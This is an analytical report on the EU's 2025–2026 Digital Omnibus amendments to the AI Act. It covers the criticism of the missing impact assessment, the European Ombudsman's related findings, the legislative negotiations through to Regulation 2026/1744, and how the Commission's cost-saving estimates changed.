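Shortly before the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, civil society organisations and trade unions called in a public letter for a halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act. After publication, critics also objected to how the Commission had prepared the proposal and disputed that such significant amendments were merely "technical".

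### The first objections, November 2025 to March 2026

Amnesty International objected mainly to the proposal's content. Its researcher Joshua Franco warned that the changes would weaken already weak transparency requirements. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, challenged the Commission's justification and argued that the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification". In February 2026 civil society groups wrote again, this time asking lawmakers to restore the registration of exempted systems. Niestadt collected these positions for Parliament's research service, along with those of industry groups, which generally welcomed the proposal.

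The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on 21 January 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. They supported the proposal's general aim and the EU-level sandbox, but opposed ending registration and removing the literacy obligation. They also wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data and were concerned that the later start could affect the protection of fundamental rights.

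Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) questioned the Commission at a hearing of the civil liberties committee on 26 January. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI proposal, said many of the changes mirrored requests from large US technology companies. He asked whether EU law would now stand only until a powerful lobby questioned it. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, came closest to raising the missing assessment. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that he wanted the Commission to show "a record" of the thinking that had led it to revise rules not yet in force.

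Birgit Sippel, another Social Democrat, criticised the amendment that would let companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. Marina Kaljurand, also a Social Democrat, asked why AI developers should get special permission to use sensitive data. Axel Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party, urged colleagues not to let the AI Act's timetable rush them, according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*. Neither Andrews nor Ermert mentions a formal request for an impact assessment.

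Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, replied that the proposal followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses. Nikolay said that the standards were late and that the Commission could either ignore this or deal with it. The reply partly answered McNamara's charge about American lobbying, but Nikolay did not give López Aguilar the record, and the reply did little to reassure those who thought the Commission had listened to businesses too much.

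AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argued that without a comprehensive impact assessment and sufficient data, both the Digital Omnibus on AI and the companion Digital Omnibus could be annulled in court. The Jacques Delors Centre was more cautious, noting that the EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but does require lawmakers to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The outcome of a challenge would therefore depend on the quality of the staff working document and any other information available to Parliament and the Council. The think tank considered the companion Digital Omnibus especially vulnerable to a challenge because it would narrow the definition of personal data.

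### The Ombudsman's inquiry into other proposals

On 25 November 2025, six days after the AI proposal, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared four earlier proposals. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and can make recommendations but cannot overturn a law. Critics of the digital package cited the finding, but the inquiry did not cover digital law. Civil society organisations had filed all the complaints between July 2024 and April 2025, before the AI proposal. The Ombudsman does not appear to have opened a separate case on the digital proposals.

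The Commission made all four proposals without an impact assessment and told the Ombudsman that they were urgent. Two, from November 2023, dealt with migrant smuggling. The third, from March 2024, loosened environmental conditions for farmers after protests. The fourth, from February 2025, would relax companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights harm.

The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, but found that it defined urgency so broadly that any situation could qualify if its political leaders wished. The Commission also kept poor records. In the supply-chain case, the only written record of the decision was an email in which a senior official asked for a staff working document without giving a reason. The Commission's departments then had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. In the farming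 case, the Commission published its supporting analysis seven months after the law passed.

Anjinho did not object in principle to replacing an impact assessment with a staff working document. She also did not judge whether the documents were good enough, which she considered primarily a matter for Parliament and the Council. But she noted that in two of the cases the Commission had relied on impact assessments made years earlier, which could raise "legitimate doubts" about how complete the evidence was. In such cases, she wrote, the Commission should explain whether the old results still hold. The Ombudsman did not examine SWD(2025) 836, which also draws on an older assessment, the one from 2021.

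The Commission defended the AI proposal on the grounds that there were no options to compare, so the findings on urgency do not apply to it. The migrant-smuggling case is a closer parallel. In that case, the Commission wrote that urgent operational needs left it little or no choice, and Anjinho objected that it had not explained how urgency limited its options.

In its reply on the supply-chain proposal, the European Commission argued that a matter can be urgent without a sudden event, because Europe's weak competitiveness was urgent in itself. In February 2026 it nevertheless promised to record exceptions and justify them in the explanatory memorandum. It also required the substitute documents to at least define the problem, describe the chosen measures and assess their key impacts.

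In an April policy paper, the Commission listed what could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho found this too vague. She closed the cases on 23 June, a week after Parliament approved the AI law, and said she would judge the promises once the Commission had revised its rules, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026).

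The April paper also creates a category of "targeted initiatives", which improve how a law works without significantly altering its objectives. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board will only make recommendations on these, but will still give a formal opinion on major proposals. The Commission had described its AI amendments as targeted, so a similar proposal in future might have an impact assessment but receive a weaker check from the Board.

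Parliament can also commission substitute impact assessments itself, as it did for the migrant-smuggling proposals. By 30 March 2026 the Jacques Delors Centre considered it too late to do this for the AI proposal. It suggested instead that MEPs on the civil liberties and industry committees request an assessment of the most important parts of the Digital Omnibus, which would take some months. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, had also called for a full assessment of the digital package. The Digital Omnibus was still under negotiation in mid-June, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), so there was still time for one.

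### Whether there was time

Nikolay's reply to the MEPs was mainly an argument about lack of time, and the dates support it. Although Parliament and the Council worked quickly, the law entered into force only six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start, and a full impact assessment would have taken far longer than that.

The deadline was a much stronger reason to hurry the postponement of the high-risk rules than to hurry the other changes. In February 2025, the Commission had made separate proposals to postpone the sustainability rules and to change their content. Parliament and the Council passed the postponement by April and took longer over the content. A separate postponement of the high-risk rules could likewise have removed the time pressure, leaving the Commission free to assess the changes to literacy, registration and supervision.

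The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted something close to this. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (February 2026), it urged lawmakers to settle the dates first and then "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice". It expected such an assessment to support deeper cuts, whereas the NGOs expected one to expose the harm. In the sustainability case, the Commission had explained that it would not propose a delay alone because companies would not have known what it intended to do next. That is a fair concern about a major revision, but it hardly applies to ending a registration duty that, by the Commission's estimate, cost each company EUR 100.

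Many in industry thought the Commission had proposed too little. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA did not want the high-risk rules to start until a year after the standards were ready. On 12 March several business organisations asked lawmakers to deal with AI in regulated products through the product laws instead of the AI Act. The next day the German AI Association (2026) welcomed the package but warned that companies could not plan around a start date that depended on a Commission decision.

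The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo still held this view after the law had passed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. An impact assessment could have tested this criticism too, because it would have had to compare a delay with lighter requirements.

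### From the proposal to the Official Journal

Parliament's first draft report made only minor changes to the proposal. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* describes them as "no real brake" on the Commission's ambitions. The Council's position, adopted on 13 March 2026, went further. It set fixed start dates instead of letting the Commission trigger the start, brought back registration in a simpler form and restored the words "strictly necessary" to the rule on sensitive data.

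Parliament's two responsible committees then adopted their position on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. They also wanted fixed dates and simplified registration, and they kept a duty on companies to support AI literacy. The full Parliament agreed its position on 26 March. Negotiations with the Council began the same day and ended with a deal on 7 May.

NGOs welcomed the return of registration but opposed the deal as a whole. On 11 May, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) accused the Commission in *AI Omnibus* (2026) of making far-reaching changes without a proper impact assessment or robust consultation. It wrote that the Commission had mainly invited companies to its "reality check" meetings and left out civil society.

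The first half of this charge is correct for the meeting on the AI Act, but the second half is too strong, because the organisers also invited two civil society organisations and others could answer the call for evidence. ECNL has a stronger case about the Advisory Forum, because the Commission had still not set it up. The AI Act created the forum so that businesses, academics and civil society could advise the Commission.

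In June nine organisations, including ECNL, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, published a joint analysis, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), and urged MEPs to reject the deal. The analysis, coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the Commission should have supported the AI Act with guidance, money and enforcement staff instead of reopening it. The organisations fear that companies will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. AlgorithmWatch's paper, also titled *The AI Omnibus*, criticises the process for weak evidence, the missing assessment, too little consultation and a rushed timetable.

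The NGOs applied the same standard to an amendment whose purpose they supported. Parliament and the Council had added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EDRi and its partners called these harms real but objected that lawmakers had rushed the ban, although the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

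The two institutions also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Neither change was in the Commission's proposal, so SWD(2025) 836 does not estimate their effects, and lawmakers had even less Commission analysis of them than of the original amendments.

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

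The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. Companies gained the certainty that the German AI Association had asked for, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. People affected by high-risk systems may therefore wait longer for protection than the Commission's argument about missing standards would justify.

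### What became of the priced measures

The Commission's estimate of EUR 297.2 million to EUR 433.2 million a year applies to the November 2025 proposal. Parliament and the Council kept some of the five measures on which the estimate was based and rewrote others.

| Priced measure | In the adopted law | Effect on the yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Later start of the high-risk rules | Kept, with fixed dates | EUR 68–204 million still applies, but only until the rules start |
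| AI literacy | Changed: companies must support literacy but need not ensure a sufficient level | Less than EUR 222.75 million, by an unknown amount |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | Kept | EUR 2.5 million, unchanged |
| No registration of exempted systems | Dropped: companies must still register but give less information | A fraction of EUR 148,500 |
| Supervision by the AI Office | Kept, with a changed scope | About EUR 3.7 million, now uncertain in both directions |

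The change to AI literacy matters most. The Commission had assumed that each company would save the full EUR 1,000 a year because its obligation would disappear. Under the adopted text, companies must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They no longer have to guess what level of literacy is sufficient, but they may want to document the measures they take. For every EUR 100 that the new duty costs per company, the total saving falls by about EUR 22 million.

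In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, EU legislators accepted the Commission's finding that the old obligation burdened companies, particularly small ones. They did not accept its conclusion that the duty should pass entirely to public authorities. ECNL thinks the weaker duty will leave some staff without the skills or confidence to challenge an AI system's decisions.

The legislators rejected the Commission's reasoning on registration outright and called the register "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to enter the member states where they offer the system or their reasons for claiming the exemption. EDRi and ECNL argue that this makes the register much less useful, because outsiders would need those reasons to check the claim. Authorities will still know which providers to ask for the full assessment.

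The AI Office's powers now also cover cases where two companies in the same group develop the model and the system. But national authorities will still supervise some systems, particularly in areas that already have specialised supervisors, and most organisations that use the systems. The more specialists countries have to keep, the fewer of the estimated 62 posts the change will save.

If the literacy and registration savings disappeared and the Commission's other figures held, total savings would be about EUR 74 million to EUR 210 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay. Once the high-risk rules apply in full, in August 2028, only about EUR 6 million a year would remain, plus whatever companies still save on literacy.

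The changes to machinery and safety components could save companies more than the delay will, and for longer, because they permanently reduce the number of systems directly subject to the high-risk rules. Manufacturers will still face some AI requirements under machinery law, so the net saving depends on rules and standards that the EU has yet to write.
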